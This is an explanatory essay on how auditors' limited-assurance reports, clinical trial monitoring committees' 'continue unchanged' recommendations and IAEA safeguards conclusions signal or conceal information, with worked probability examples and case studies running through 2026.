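The PCAOB also inspects audit firms. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American auditors, explains in its *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) that inspections lead to reports and then to remedial work by the firms. According to the American Accounting Association's *AudNews Summer 2025* (2025), inspectors concluded that the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. An unsupported opinion doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, and the inspectors deliberately include riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. But these were full audits, which are supposed to provide the higher level of assurance.

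Legal liability is weaker for a review than for an audit. Investors can sue an auditor under Section 11 over an audit report in an offering document. According to PCAOB standards, SEC rules exclude review reports from that liability, and the auditor should make sure the offering document says so. Investors could still sue for fraud, but they would have to show that the auditor knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, not merely careless. On the earlier account of costly signalling, the threat of a fraud suit helps deter auditors from lying but does little to make them check more carefully.

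### When the auditor cannot give the usual wording

If the auditor at Fenwick had found a material error that management refused to correct, AS 4105 would have required the auditor to go to the audit committee before the company filed its quarterly report. If the committee had not responded properly either, the auditor would have had to consider resigning from both the review and the annual audit. Many disputes presumably end at one of these earlier stages, with a correction that outsiders never hear about.

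When the dispute reaches the published report, the auditor can usually explain it. The PCAOB's *AS 4105 ARM Amendment* gives a model report for a company that has left a tax dispute out of its accounts. The auditor keeps the usual sentence but adds "with the exception of the matter(s) described", then discloses that the company is contesting a tax claim, along with the years involved and the approximate amount. Professional confidentiality doesn't prevent this disclosure, because the standards require the auditor to give readers the missing information where practicable, an exception that a company under a gag order doesn't have.

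An accountant giving limited assurance under ISAE 3000 can also issue an adverse conclusion, which means the information as a whole is misstated, or a disclaimer, which means there wasn't enough evidence to reach any conclusion. The PCAOB's rules for full audits don't allow an auditor to disclaim an opinion because they believe the accounts contain material errors. An auditor might otherwise be tempted to do so, since "we could not tell" is easier to say to a paying client than "this is wrong". An auditor who does disclaim must give all the substantive reasons.

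For American quarterly reviews, the rules are less helpful to readers. If the auditor can't finish the review, for example because management won't sign the representation letter, it has no proper basis for a review report and doesn't issue one. Since most companies never publish a clean review report either, outsiders may notice only that the quarterly filing is late. Readers can learn more from the annual report. If the auditor could not review the quarterly figures in it, the auditor has to say so, and the PCAOB's model wording gives problems with the company's internal controls as the reason.

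| Outcome | Usual cause | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified conclusion | A material error or a gap in the evidence, limited to part of the information | The matter concerned and often its size |
| Adverse conclusion | Errors that affect the information as a whole | The reasons and, where practicable, the main effects |
| Disclaimer | Too little evidence for any conclusion | Why the evidence was insufficient |
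| Unfinished US quarterly review | Missing information, poor controls or an unsigned letter from management | Often only that the filing is late |
| Auditor's resignation | Lost trust in management, or ordinary commercial reasons | The fact of the departure and certain disagreements |
| Lawyer's withdrawal | The client is using the lawyer's work for fraud, among other reasons | Sometimes only that the lawyer no longer stands by a document |

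An American listed company has four business days to announce that its auditor has left. PCAOB standard AS 1310 also requires the auditor to notify the SEC directly, so the company can't keep the departure quiet. In its announcement, the company must say whether the auditor resigned and describe certain recent disagreements about accounting, but it doesn't have to give a general reason. The former auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. In Britain, an auditor leaving a listed company must always give the company a statement of its reasons.

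Ernst & Young was unusually blunt when it resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, in October 2024. It wrote that, because of information that had recently come to its attention, it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". The letter didn't identify a false figure, but Super Micro's shares fell by about a third on the day the company made it public.

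A special committee of Super Micro's board later reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management. In February 2025 a new auditor, BDO, gave a clean opinion on the accounts, with no restatement, but found that the company's internal controls were ineffective. If BDO was right, readers who took the resignation as proof of false accounts were mistaken. The resignation was still a reasonable warning, because an auditor that can't believe management's answers can't complete a review, even if the accounts are accurate.

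Lawyers can usually explain less than auditors, because their duty of confidentiality to a client is stricter and they have no published report in which to set out a disagreement. A lawyer who refuses to sign a negative-assurance letter can stop an offering, because the banks won't complete the sale without the letter, but the public may see only that the company has postponed the deal.

If a lawyer discovers that a client is using an earlier letter to commit fraud, the American Bar Association's model rules allow a "noisy withdrawal", in which the lawyer resigns and tells the letter's recipients that it has been withdrawn. Like readers who notice that a warrant canary has disappeared, they may learn that something is wrong without learning what. The model rules now also allow lawyers to reveal more in some cases of fraud to prevent serious financial harm, though each state decides which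 version to adopt. In 2002 the SEC proposed requiring lawyers for listed companies to make a noisy withdrawal in certain cases and notify the regulator, but it never adopted that part of its rules.

The case of OPM Leasing, an American computer-leasing company, shows why a quiet withdrawal can be worse than none. In 1980 its law firm resigned after learning that the company had been obtaining loans with forged documents, but it didn't tell the lawyers who took over about the fraud. They unknowingly helped OPM close more fraudulent loans.

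### Do readers notice the difference?

Critics of limited assurance say that the negative wording gives investors comfort that the auditor's work doesn't justify. Ceres, an American non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, has said that limited assurance on climate data is of little value and "may convey a false sense of comfort". One reply is that the auditor describes the limited work accurately and warns readers in the same report that it was limited. Both could be right, since readers can read too much into an accurate statement, and experiments have tested whether they do.

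Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, gave some participants a limited-assurance report and others a reasonable-assurance report. Some reports of each type also contained "contrasting statements", sentences comparing the report's level of evidence and assurance with that of the other type. Without these statements, participants couldn't tell the two levels apart, so the difference between "in our opinion" and "nothing has come to our attention" evidently meant little to them.

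Low and Boo also tested the usual practice, in which only the limited-assurance report contains the comparison. In that case, only readers who already knew more about assurance could distinguish the levels. When both reports included the comparison, less informed readers could too. Including it in both adds only a sentence or two to the stronger report, but ISAE 3000, which the IAASB published the following year, requires it only in the weaker one.

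In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) compared investors' confidence with auditors'. They recruited 110 auditors, who averaged almost nine years' experience, and 117 MBA students to stand in for private investors. Everyone read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had beaten its target for reducing water use, along with an auditor's report giving either limited or reasonable assurance. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 11, their confidence that the water disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

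| Average confidence | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The students trusted limited assurance less than reasonable assurance, but the drop was only about half as large as it was for the auditors. With reasonable assurance, the two groups barely differed. The evidence that the gap between the groups is wider for limited assurance is modest. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only because Bhaskar and colleagues had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test (p = 0.042). A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

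Answers to the separate questions suggest that the negative wording fails to tell students that a disclosure's accuracy is less certain. Among the half of participants who read that the company had followed reporting standards aimed at investors, students rated accuracy almost the same with limited assurance (7.00) as with reasonable assurance (7.03), while auditors rated it 5.72 and 7.26. The students did rate completeness lower with limited assurance, at 5.48 compared with 6.30. They may have understood the weaker report to mean that the auditor could have overlooked something, without concluding that the reported figures were less reliable. With about 30 people in each group, this is only a suggestion, and the pattern was different among participants who read about standards aimed at a wider audience.

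The gap could be larger or smaller outside the laboratory. It could be larger because many real investors never read the auditor's report, while participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. It could be smaller because professional investors might do better than students. Bhaskar and colleagues treat the auditors' ratings as a description of what auditors believe, without assuming that those beliefs are correct. Nobody in the experiment read a disclosure with no assurance, so the results can't show whether limited assurance gave the students any extra comfort.

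The objection is therefore partly right. Readers understand that limited assurance is weaker, at least when the report explains the difference and they read it carefully, but they seem to underestimate how much weaker. That gives companies a reason to buy limited assurance, which is cheaper. Bhaskar and colleagues cite figures showing that 66% of the S&P 500 companies that published sustainability reports for 2023 paid for assurance on at least part of them. Among the thousand or so largest American companies, fewer than 10% of those reporting chose reasonable assurance.

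## What does a trial committee reveal when it says "continue unchanged"?

A data monitoring committee (DMC) has to keep even good news secret, whereas an auditor who finds a problem can usually describe it in the published report. After most meetings, the DMC tells the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed. The committee has access to all the trial's data, so readers have less reason to worry that it looked at too little than they do with a half-year review. But its recommendation can still give outsiders a clue to the secret results, and whether the clue is encouraging depends on rules they may not know.

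The current American guidance is FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). FDA's 2024 draft replacement was still neither final nor in effect in mid-2026, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an article from Advarra, which sells services to trial sponsors. Both versions are advice rather than law, and they largely agree on how to handle secret results.

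### Why interim results stay secret

A trial gives a fair answer only if doctors and patients act the same way in both groups until the end. According to the FDA, a doctor who knows the early trend may recruit different patients or monitor them differently. Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017) add in *Data monitoring committees* that people who have prejudged the result may be less willing to join the trial, keep taking the treatment or stay until the end.

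Early trends are also often wrong. Fleming and colleagues cite a trial testing whether naltrexone-bupropion, a weight-loss drug, was safe for the heart. In March 2015 the drug's maker, Orexigen, disclosed a patent containing results from the first quarter of the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths that the trial planned to count. The rate of these events was 41% lower on the drug. By the time half the planned number had occurred, the difference had shrunk to 12%, which chance could easily explain. After the leak, the trial's leaders could not complete it, so it did not settle whether the drug was safe for the heart.

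Sponsors also need to stay ignorant because a large trial can last for years, and in that time a rival's results, a new diagnostic test or slow recruitment may justify changing the plan. A sponsor that hasn't seen the interim comparison can change the main outcome measure without anyone suspecting that it chose the one that favored its drug. FDA warns that if the sponsor has seen the comparison, the resulting bias may be impossible to measure or correct. Even one employee who knows the result can give it away with a facial expression in a planning meeting. FDA also treats results labeled only "group A" and "group B" as unblinded, since a reader can often guess which is which.

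Secrecy raises an ethical problem, because patients may go on joining a trial after the committee has begun to suspect that one treatment is better. Trials differ in how strong that suspicion must be before the committee speaks. In *ADEPT*, a trial of when to start milk feeds for high-risk premature babies, the committee was to alert the trial's leaders if it saw "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that part of the protocol was clearly right or wrong. Under that rule, a committee could think one feeding plan was probably better and still say nothing.

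### From the closed session to the one-line report

Before each meeting, statisticians who take no part in running the trial prepare a report in two parts. The open part gives figures for all patients together, such as how many have joined or dropped out and how promptly clinics send in their data. The closed part compares outcomes by treatment. The sponsor's representatives and lead investigators can attend an open session to discuss the open part. They leave before the closed session, where the committee and the statisticians review the closed part. Afterwards the committee may meet the sponsor again to pass on its recommendation.

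Fleming and colleagues prefer that the committee hold its closed session first. It then knows its concerns before it meets the sponsor and can decide what to ask without letting the sponsor set the agenda.

A committee's requests can also reveal information. If it asks for every patient's liver tests, the sponsor can guess what it has seen. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a public–private partnership that works to improve trials, says committees may call extra meetings and order unplanned analyses without telling the sponsor or the investigators (CTTI, 2025). The statisticians need the full data and some spare money from the start, because having to ask the sponsor for them later could also reveal the committee's concerns.

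When the committee recommends a change, it has to give reasons, but CTTI wants these limited to the minimum needed for clarity. CTTI also suggests that the sponsor reply in writing instead of questioning the committee in person. Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues (2017), in *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative*, say the advice should go to a leadership group with the authority to act on it, not to the people who run the trial from day to day.

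They also discourage voting, and confidentiality is again a good reason. A sponsor who learned that the committee had voted three to two to continue would know that something had alarmed two of its members. Calis and colleagues nevertheless allow a committee to describe its disagreements in a formal statement, provided it doesn't say who held which view, although such a statement can still reveal something about the results.

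The committee keeps the closed minutes to itself until the trial ends. The sponsor and regulators can then read them, and FDA may ask for the data behind each interim analysis. A committee that recommended continuing despite clear harm would therefore face exposure within a few years, whereas a company that published a false warrant canary might never be found out.

### How the stopping rules leak information

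A trial's stopping rules make "continue" informative. Statisticians compare two groups with a z-score, which measures the difference between them relative to what chance would typically produce. If a drug does nothing, z exceeds 1.96 in its favour only 2.5% of the time, and trials commonly use 1.96 as the threshold for success. But a committee that applied this threshold at every meeting would give a useless drug several chances to pass by luck. The O'Brien-Fleming method, a common solution, sets a very high threshold early and a lower one at the end.

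Suppose a hypothetical trial has two looks at the data, one halfway through and one at the end. The O'Brien-Fleming thresholds are about 2.80 at the first look and 1.98 at the second. The sponsor has recruited enough patients to give the trial a 90% chance of showing the drug's effect if that effect is as large as the sponsor assumed (90% power). For simplicity, assume the drug has either exactly that effect or none, and that a reader initially thinks the two are equally likely.

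If the drug works, z at the halfway point will average about 2.30, with a standard deviation of 1. It will fall short of 2.80 about 69% of the time, and the committee will then say "continue". If the drug does nothing, the committee will say "continue" 99.7% of the time. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the drug works at 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.997), or about 41%, after the committee says "continue". The announcement is mildly bad news because a working drug is more likely than a useless one to end the trial early.

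Many trials also have a futility rule for stopping early when they are unlikely to show a benefit. Suppose the committee also stops if z is below 0.5, which happens 69% of the time with a useless drug and about 4% of the time with a working one. The committee now says "continue" only when z is between 0.5 and 2.80, which happens 65% of the time with a working drug and 31% of the time with a useless one. After a "continue", the probability that the drug works rises to about 68%.

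| Stopping rules at the first look | Chance of "continue" if the drug works | Chance of "continue" if it doesn't | Probability that it works, given "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if z is above 2.80 | 69% | 99.7% | 41% |
| Stop if z is above 2.80 or below 0.5 | 65% | 31% | 68% |
| Stop if z is above 2.80 or below −0.5 | 69% | 69% | 50% |

The same sentence is mildly bad news in the first trial and mildly good news in the second. A reader who doesn't know whether the trial has a futility rule can't tell which. In the third trial, the futility line is just low enough to cancel the effect of the upper threshold, so the sentence gives no evidence about whether the drug works.

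Outsiders learn much more from a decision to stop. In the second trial, stopping for benefit would raise the probability that the drug works to about 99%, and stopping for futility would lower it to about 5%.

A drug's effect can also fall between the two extremes. If the drug were half as good as the sponsor hoped, the second trial would continue past its first look about 69% of the time, slightly more often than if the drug met expectations. "Continue" is therefore quite compatible with a modest effect that will have difficulty reaching the final threshold.

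### What "continue" says about harm

Patients and ethics boards are more likely to care whether the treatment is hurting people. Committees generally need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Even so, "continue" can be weak evidence of safety.

FDA gives the example of heart attacks in a trial of a diabetes drug. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people, so no single case can show that the drug is to blame, and the committee has to compare the groups. Suppose 500 patients in each group have reached the halfway point, and the drug doubles the risk of a heart attack over that time from 2% to 4%. The committee can expect about 20 heart attacks on the drug and 10 in the other group. If it stopped the trial only when the z-score for harm passed 2, it would have a little over a 40% chance of catching the problem at this review. A reader who had put the chance of such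 a harm at 10% should lower it only to about 6% after hearing "continue".

The committee also weighs harm against benefit. FDA notes that a committee may reasonably let a trial go on even when it suspects the treatment is causing a serious side effect. "Continue" therefore means only that the members didn't think any harm they saw was a reason to stop.

A committee may hesitate to stop a trial because stopping is hard to reverse. Calis and colleagues point out that recruitment often doesn't recover after even a temporary suspension, and that nobody can undo a stop once the sponsor has learned which patients got which treatment. Some of the people involved also have a financial interest in continuing. Fleming and colleagues describe organisations that run a trial, prepare the committee's reports, and lose work if the trial ends early. They also cite an unpublished survey in which only 8% of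 committee members said they had received training for the role. None of this shows that committees often miss harm, but it does mean that access to all the data doesn't guarantee they will find it.

### How committees limit the leak

The committee's main defence against revealing interim results is to use a standard sentence. In the second trial above, it would use the same words for a z of 0.6 and a z of 2.7, although a reader who knew the exact z would put the probability that the drug works at about 22% in the first case and 97% in the second. If the committee wrote "continue, with great interest" after the better result, it would undo this protection for later meetings too, because readers would notice if the extra words were missing next time.

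Keeping the thresholds unpublished also limits what "continue" reveals. Someone who thinks the first two sets of rules in the table are equally likely should move only from 50% to about 51% after hearing it. But a trial also needs to fix its rules in advance, so that nobody can accuse the committee of adjusting them to suit the results. A sponsor can do both by giving the rules to the regulator before the first look without publishing them. FDA typically asks for the final monitoring plan at that stage.

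"Continue" also tells outsiders less when the rules don't bind the committee. CTTI wants each committee's charter to specify whether its statistical rules are binding. If the committee in the second trial ignored the futility rule half the time, whether or not the drug worked, "continue" would again raise the probability only to about 51%. With rules for benefit, however, committees have more freedom to continue after results cross the upper threshold than to stop before they reach it. FDA expects committees to use their judgement when results cross the threshold, for instance if new safety worries make the overall balance unclear. But if a committee stops a trial for benefit before that point, the trial loses its protection against a false positive, and the result may be hard to interpret.

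Outsiders who hear of an emergency meeting will assume something is wrong, so meeting on a fixed schedule keeps the timing from adding to the message. The date can still reveal a little in some trials, which hold their first look at the data after a set number of deaths or heart attacks, because it shows how quickly these are happening across both groups combined.

Vagueness harms readers less in "continue unchanged" than in most negative-assurance statements. The statement should assure patients and ethics boards that an informed group sees no reason to intervene, without revealing whether the drug appears to be working. Hiding the futility threshold makes it harder to infer how the drug is doing, but leaves most of the assurance intact.

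### Requests for a little more

Funders and regulators sometimes ask for more than the standard sentence. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* describes a heart trial whose investigators wanted more money. Before agreeing, the funder asked for the trial's conditional power, which is the chance, given the results so far, that the trial would succeed if it ran to the end. The committee refused because it thought the figure would reveal those results.

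The earlier example shows that it was right to worry. If that committee reported a conditional power of 69%, assuming the drug works as hoped, anyone who knew the design could calculate that z was about 1.0. A conditional power of 93% would mean z was about 2.0. The funder had a legitimate reason to ask, since it didn't want to pay for a hopeless trial. A futility rule agreed beforehand would have protected its money without revealing a number.

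A regulator's request is harder to refuse. RECOVERY was a very large trial of treatments for patients in hospital with Covid-19. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, asked the committee several times to suspend recruitment or hand over unblinded figures on deaths. The committee kept to its principle of not disclosing such analyses. It argued that regulators judge a finished trial most objectively if they took no part in monitoring it, and that seeing even part of the data might lead them to close a treatment arm too soon. The argument is persuasive as long as the committee is competent. But the regulator, which answers to the public for the safety of medicines, had to rely on a group whose evidence it could not see.

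Sponsors may also want to know how a trial is going before they build a factory or plan the next study. FDA advises against asking. If a sponsor has a compelling need to know, the agency suggests written questions with yes-or-no answers, shared with as few employees as possible. It also advises those employees to avoid doing anything that would help others infer the answer. This may be the hardest part to follow, because the sponsor asked in order to act on the answer, and people will notice if it starts building the factory soon afterward.

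### When the trial visibly changes

An adaptive trial's plan allows certain changes based on interim results, such as recruiting more patients or dropping a dose. These changes are harder to hide than a committee's reasons, and they can reveal much more than "continue" does.

Suppose a sponsor plans to recruit 1,000 patients, and a published formula resets the total after the first interim look to give 90% power for the effect seen so far. The number of patients a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the number. If the total goes up to 1,500, a reader can work out the interim result by taking the square root of 1,000/1,500, which shows that the drug is doing about 82% as well as the sponsor had assumed.

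Without the formula, a reader can't work this out, or even tell whether an increase in patients is good or bad news. Some designs add patients only when the results look promising but not yet convincing, so an increase is good news. In others, an increase means the effect is smaller than expected. And if the sponsor enlarges the trial because fewer patients than expected are having heart attacks in both groups combined, the increase doesn't show which group is ahead.

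FDA wants sponsors to specify any unblinded adaptation in advance and to carry it out while preserving the trial's integrity. Its separate 2019 guidance on adaptive designs warns that people who know both the sample-size formula and the new sample size may be able to work back to the interim result, and advises sponsors to limit how many people know the details. A sponsor can also use coarse steps, such as allowing only 1,000 or 1,500 patients, so that the change reveals a range for the interim result instead of an exact figure. Clinics may not need the new total, since they can keep recruiting until further notice.

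Outsiders' guesses about interim results can bias a trial even when they are wrong. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline on how to report adaptive trials, warns that speculation about interim effects may change how doctors treat patients and judge their outcomes. In two reviews of published adaptive trials that it cites, 52 of 68 trials and 151 of 251 trials described no measures to limit this kind of bias. Readers could not tell whether any of these trials had taken precautions without reporting them.

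### What companies announce

The sponsor decides whether to tell the public what the committee recommended. Publicly traded companies often do so in a press release, using phrases such as "continue as planned" or "continue without modification". If the company has stayed blinded, it knows no more about the comparison than its readers do, so a confident tone is no evidence that the drug is working. Executives can't trade on results they haven't seen, and FDA says that staying blinded may protect a company from securities problems.

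"The trial will continue" is weaker evidence of the committee's view than "the committee recommended that the trial continue", because the sponsor may reject advice to stop. CTTI says that a sponsor who does so should send its reasons and the committee's written advice to regulators and ethics boards, but it doesn't ask for publication. If a company misrepresents what the committee told it, the members are in a difficult position because their confidentiality agreements typically last well beyond the end of the trial. Fleming and colleagues leave open what recourse members should have.

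Investors face the same ambiguity as other readers. On the figures used above, the trial starts with about a 46% chance of a positive result. After the committee says "continue", that chance falls to about 36% if the only early stopping rule is for benefit, and rises to about 62% if the trial also stops when z is below 0.5. Two investors who read the same press release but assume different rules could reasonably trade in opposite directions.

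Some trials that continued after such a recommendation later succeeded, and others failed. In August 2017, Amarin announced that the committee for REDUCE-IT, a heart trial of a purified fish-oil drug, had recommended continuing after reviewing about 80% of the planned events. Some investors might have taken this as a bad sign, since the trial had again not been stopped early for success. In September 2018, the company reported that the drug had cut major cardiovascular events by about 25%. Its shares more than tripled that day, so investors had evidently not inferred the result from the earlier announcement.

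Merck announced in November 2015 that the committee for REVEAL, a large trial of its cholesterol drug anacetrapib, had reviewed interim results on effectiveness and recommended no changes. A month earlier, Eli Lilly had dropped a similar drug because it wasn't working. REVEAL succeeded in 2017, but the drug reduced major coronary events by only 9%, and Merck decided not to seek approval. A trial can thus pass every interim review and reach its statistical goal without producing a medicine.

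In the third example, Merck stopped a trial of verubecestat in people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease in February 2017, after the trial's committee found virtually no chance of a benefit. The same committee recommended that a second trial, in people at an earlier stage of the disease, continue unchanged. A year later, Merck stopped that trial too, because the committee thought the benefits were unlikely to outweigh the risks. The published results showed that patients on the drug had done worse than those on placebo on some measures of memory and thinking. When the committee recommended continuing the second trial, the contrast with the first could easily have looked encouraging.

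These three trials are well known because their endings were newsworthy, so they can't show how often a trial succeeds after "continue". Estimating that rate would require a list of every interim review in a given period, including unannounced ones, with each trial's stopping rules and final result. Counting press releases alone would probably mislead, since companies choose which recommendations to publicise. Pooling trials with and without futility rules would also obscure the result, because "continue" changes the chance of success in opposite directions in the two groups.

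## How do nuclear inspectors report that they found nothing?

The IAEA chooses among its graded conclusions partly according to how much access a state gives it, so a reader who knows the wordings can tell roughly how much the inspectors were able to check. A trial committee, by contrast, uses much the same sentence every time it sees no reason to intervene.

Safeguards agreements require the agency to protect the commercial and industrial secrets its inspectors learn, so it can't publish the evidence behind a conclusion. Each year its staff, the Secretariat, send their findings to the Board of Governors in a restricted report. The public gets a shorter Safeguards Statement with some background, if the Board permits it. In IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), for example, the Director General asks the Board to take note of the full report and authorise the Statement's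 release. The agency has published a statement regularly since 1979, according to *IAEA Safeguards Reaching Safeguards Conclusions*, a briefing from NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit.

### The conclusions for 2025

In 2025, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 179 of them, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the latest Statement by the Egyptian news site El Balad. The agency's inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that they also collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, and that the agency acquired more than 2,800 satellite images.

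Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which applies to all their nuclear material. Many have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state has both, the agency evaluates it for signs of diversion and of undeclared material or activities. If the agency completes the evaluation and finds none, it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. Other states with comprehensive agreements usually get a conclusion about declared material only.

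| Agreement with the agency | States in 2025 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without the Protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
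| Comprehensive agreement with the outdated small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Agreement covering particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreement with a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| Iran | 1 | None for material previously declared at several facilities |

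Iran seems to count among the 179 because the agency could still draw a conclusion about the rest of its declared material.

The five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) all get a clean statement every year even though they own nuclear weapons, because the statement covers only the civilian facilities where the agency applies safeguards.

Ukraine is one of the 63 states without the broader conclusion. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), a statement to the Board's June meeting, attributes this to conditions outside Ukraine's control that stop inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The agency found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. For the 11 states with the outdated protocol, the difficulty is legal, because the protocol suspends most of the normal reporting and inspection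 rules.

States can wait years for the broader conclusion. IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007) reports it for 32 of the 75 states that had both agreements, and IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2018* reports it for 70 of 129, or about 54%. The share was the same in 2025.

### How much, how soon and how likely

Inspectors can't look for every missing gram, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets targets for how much missing material may go undetected, and for how long. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the terms used in these targets.

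A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which one can no longer rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, only the uranium-235 is counted, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The figure is 25 kg for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for low-enriched uranium, which is higher because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a weapon.

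A timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

The agency's planners have traditionally used three levels of detection probability: 90% (high), 50% (medium) and 20% (low). Suppose a store holds 100 containers of highly enriched uranium, each with 2.5 kg of uranium-235. A state that wanted one significant quantity would have to empty ten of them. If inspectors open n containers at random, the chance that they miss all ten empty ones is:

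P(miss) = (90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × … (n factors)

After 20 containers, this chance is just under 10%, so the inspectors reach the high level. They need only seven for the medium level and three for the low one. The state could instead remove a tenth of the uranium from every container. A quick test that only detects whether uranium is present wouldn't show this, so inspectors also have to weigh and measure some containers precisely.

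Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating all this every month. If a seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody opened the store, the last measurement still holds. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If this continuity is broken, inspectors can often measure the material again, but some gaps are permanent. In June 2022 Iran removed monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. IAEA (2025) reported that the agency had lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and would not be able to restore this knowledge.

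These figures apply to checks on material the agency knows about. It has no comparable detection probability for a secret plant, because nobody can draw a random sample from sites a state has hidden.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq showed how badly readers could misjudge a state when inspectors looked only at declared material. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there and at undeclared sites.

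After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying away large parts of the enrichment equipment, and in July Iraq admitted to the programme. The agency's yearly conclusion had covered only the material under safeguards, and for that material it was apparently correct. Readers who took it to mean that Iraq had no weapons programme were mistaken.

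The old conclusion provided little reassurance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is secretly trying to build a bomb, and that one in five such states would use declared material. If inspectors would catch 90% of those, a clean statement lowers the reader's estimate only to about 8.4%. If inspectors also had a 50% chance of catching the states that use undeclared material, the estimate would fall to about 4.5%.

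The narrow scope was partly the agency's own choice. Comprehensive agreements apply to all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, but before 1991 most officials believed the agency had authority to verify only what the state had declared. Member states then asked it to look for undeclared material too. In North Korea in 1992, inspectors took samples whose chemistry showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

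In 1997 the Board approved a model text for the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and manufacturing. Inspectors can visit other buildings at a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. Traces of uranium on a wall can reveal enrichment that the state never declared. The Protocol is voluntary, however, and it isn't in force in Iran.

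### Iran and the missing assurance

Iranian officials have sometimes overstated the agency's cautious findings. In December 2015 Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said the most important point in its new report was "the non-diversion of nuclear material in Iran", according to Tasnim's *IAEA Report Affirms No Diversion of Nuclear Material in Iran* (2015). The agency had said only that it found no credible indication of diversion. The same report also assessed that Iran had made a coordinated effort to do work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003.

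In June 2025 the agency was still carrying out inspections in Iran almost daily, but it had unanswered questions about undeclared material. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that until Iran helped resolve them, the IAEA would "not be in a position to provide assurance" that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. On 12 June the Board went further and found Iran in non-compliance. The finding was based on Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, according to a later agency report published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

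Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. Iran has since let them into undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. The agency therefore lost sight of declared material as well, and its wording became progressively stronger:

- In February 2026 it reported that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).
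- In its June 2026 report it added that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*.
- On 13 November 2026 it reported that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

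This was the outcome it had warned Iran about in January.

The amount of missing material is far above the agency's targets. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA reminded Iran in July 2025 that it aims to detect the diversion of even one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025). By November 2026, the agency had not verified the stockpile for about seventeen months.

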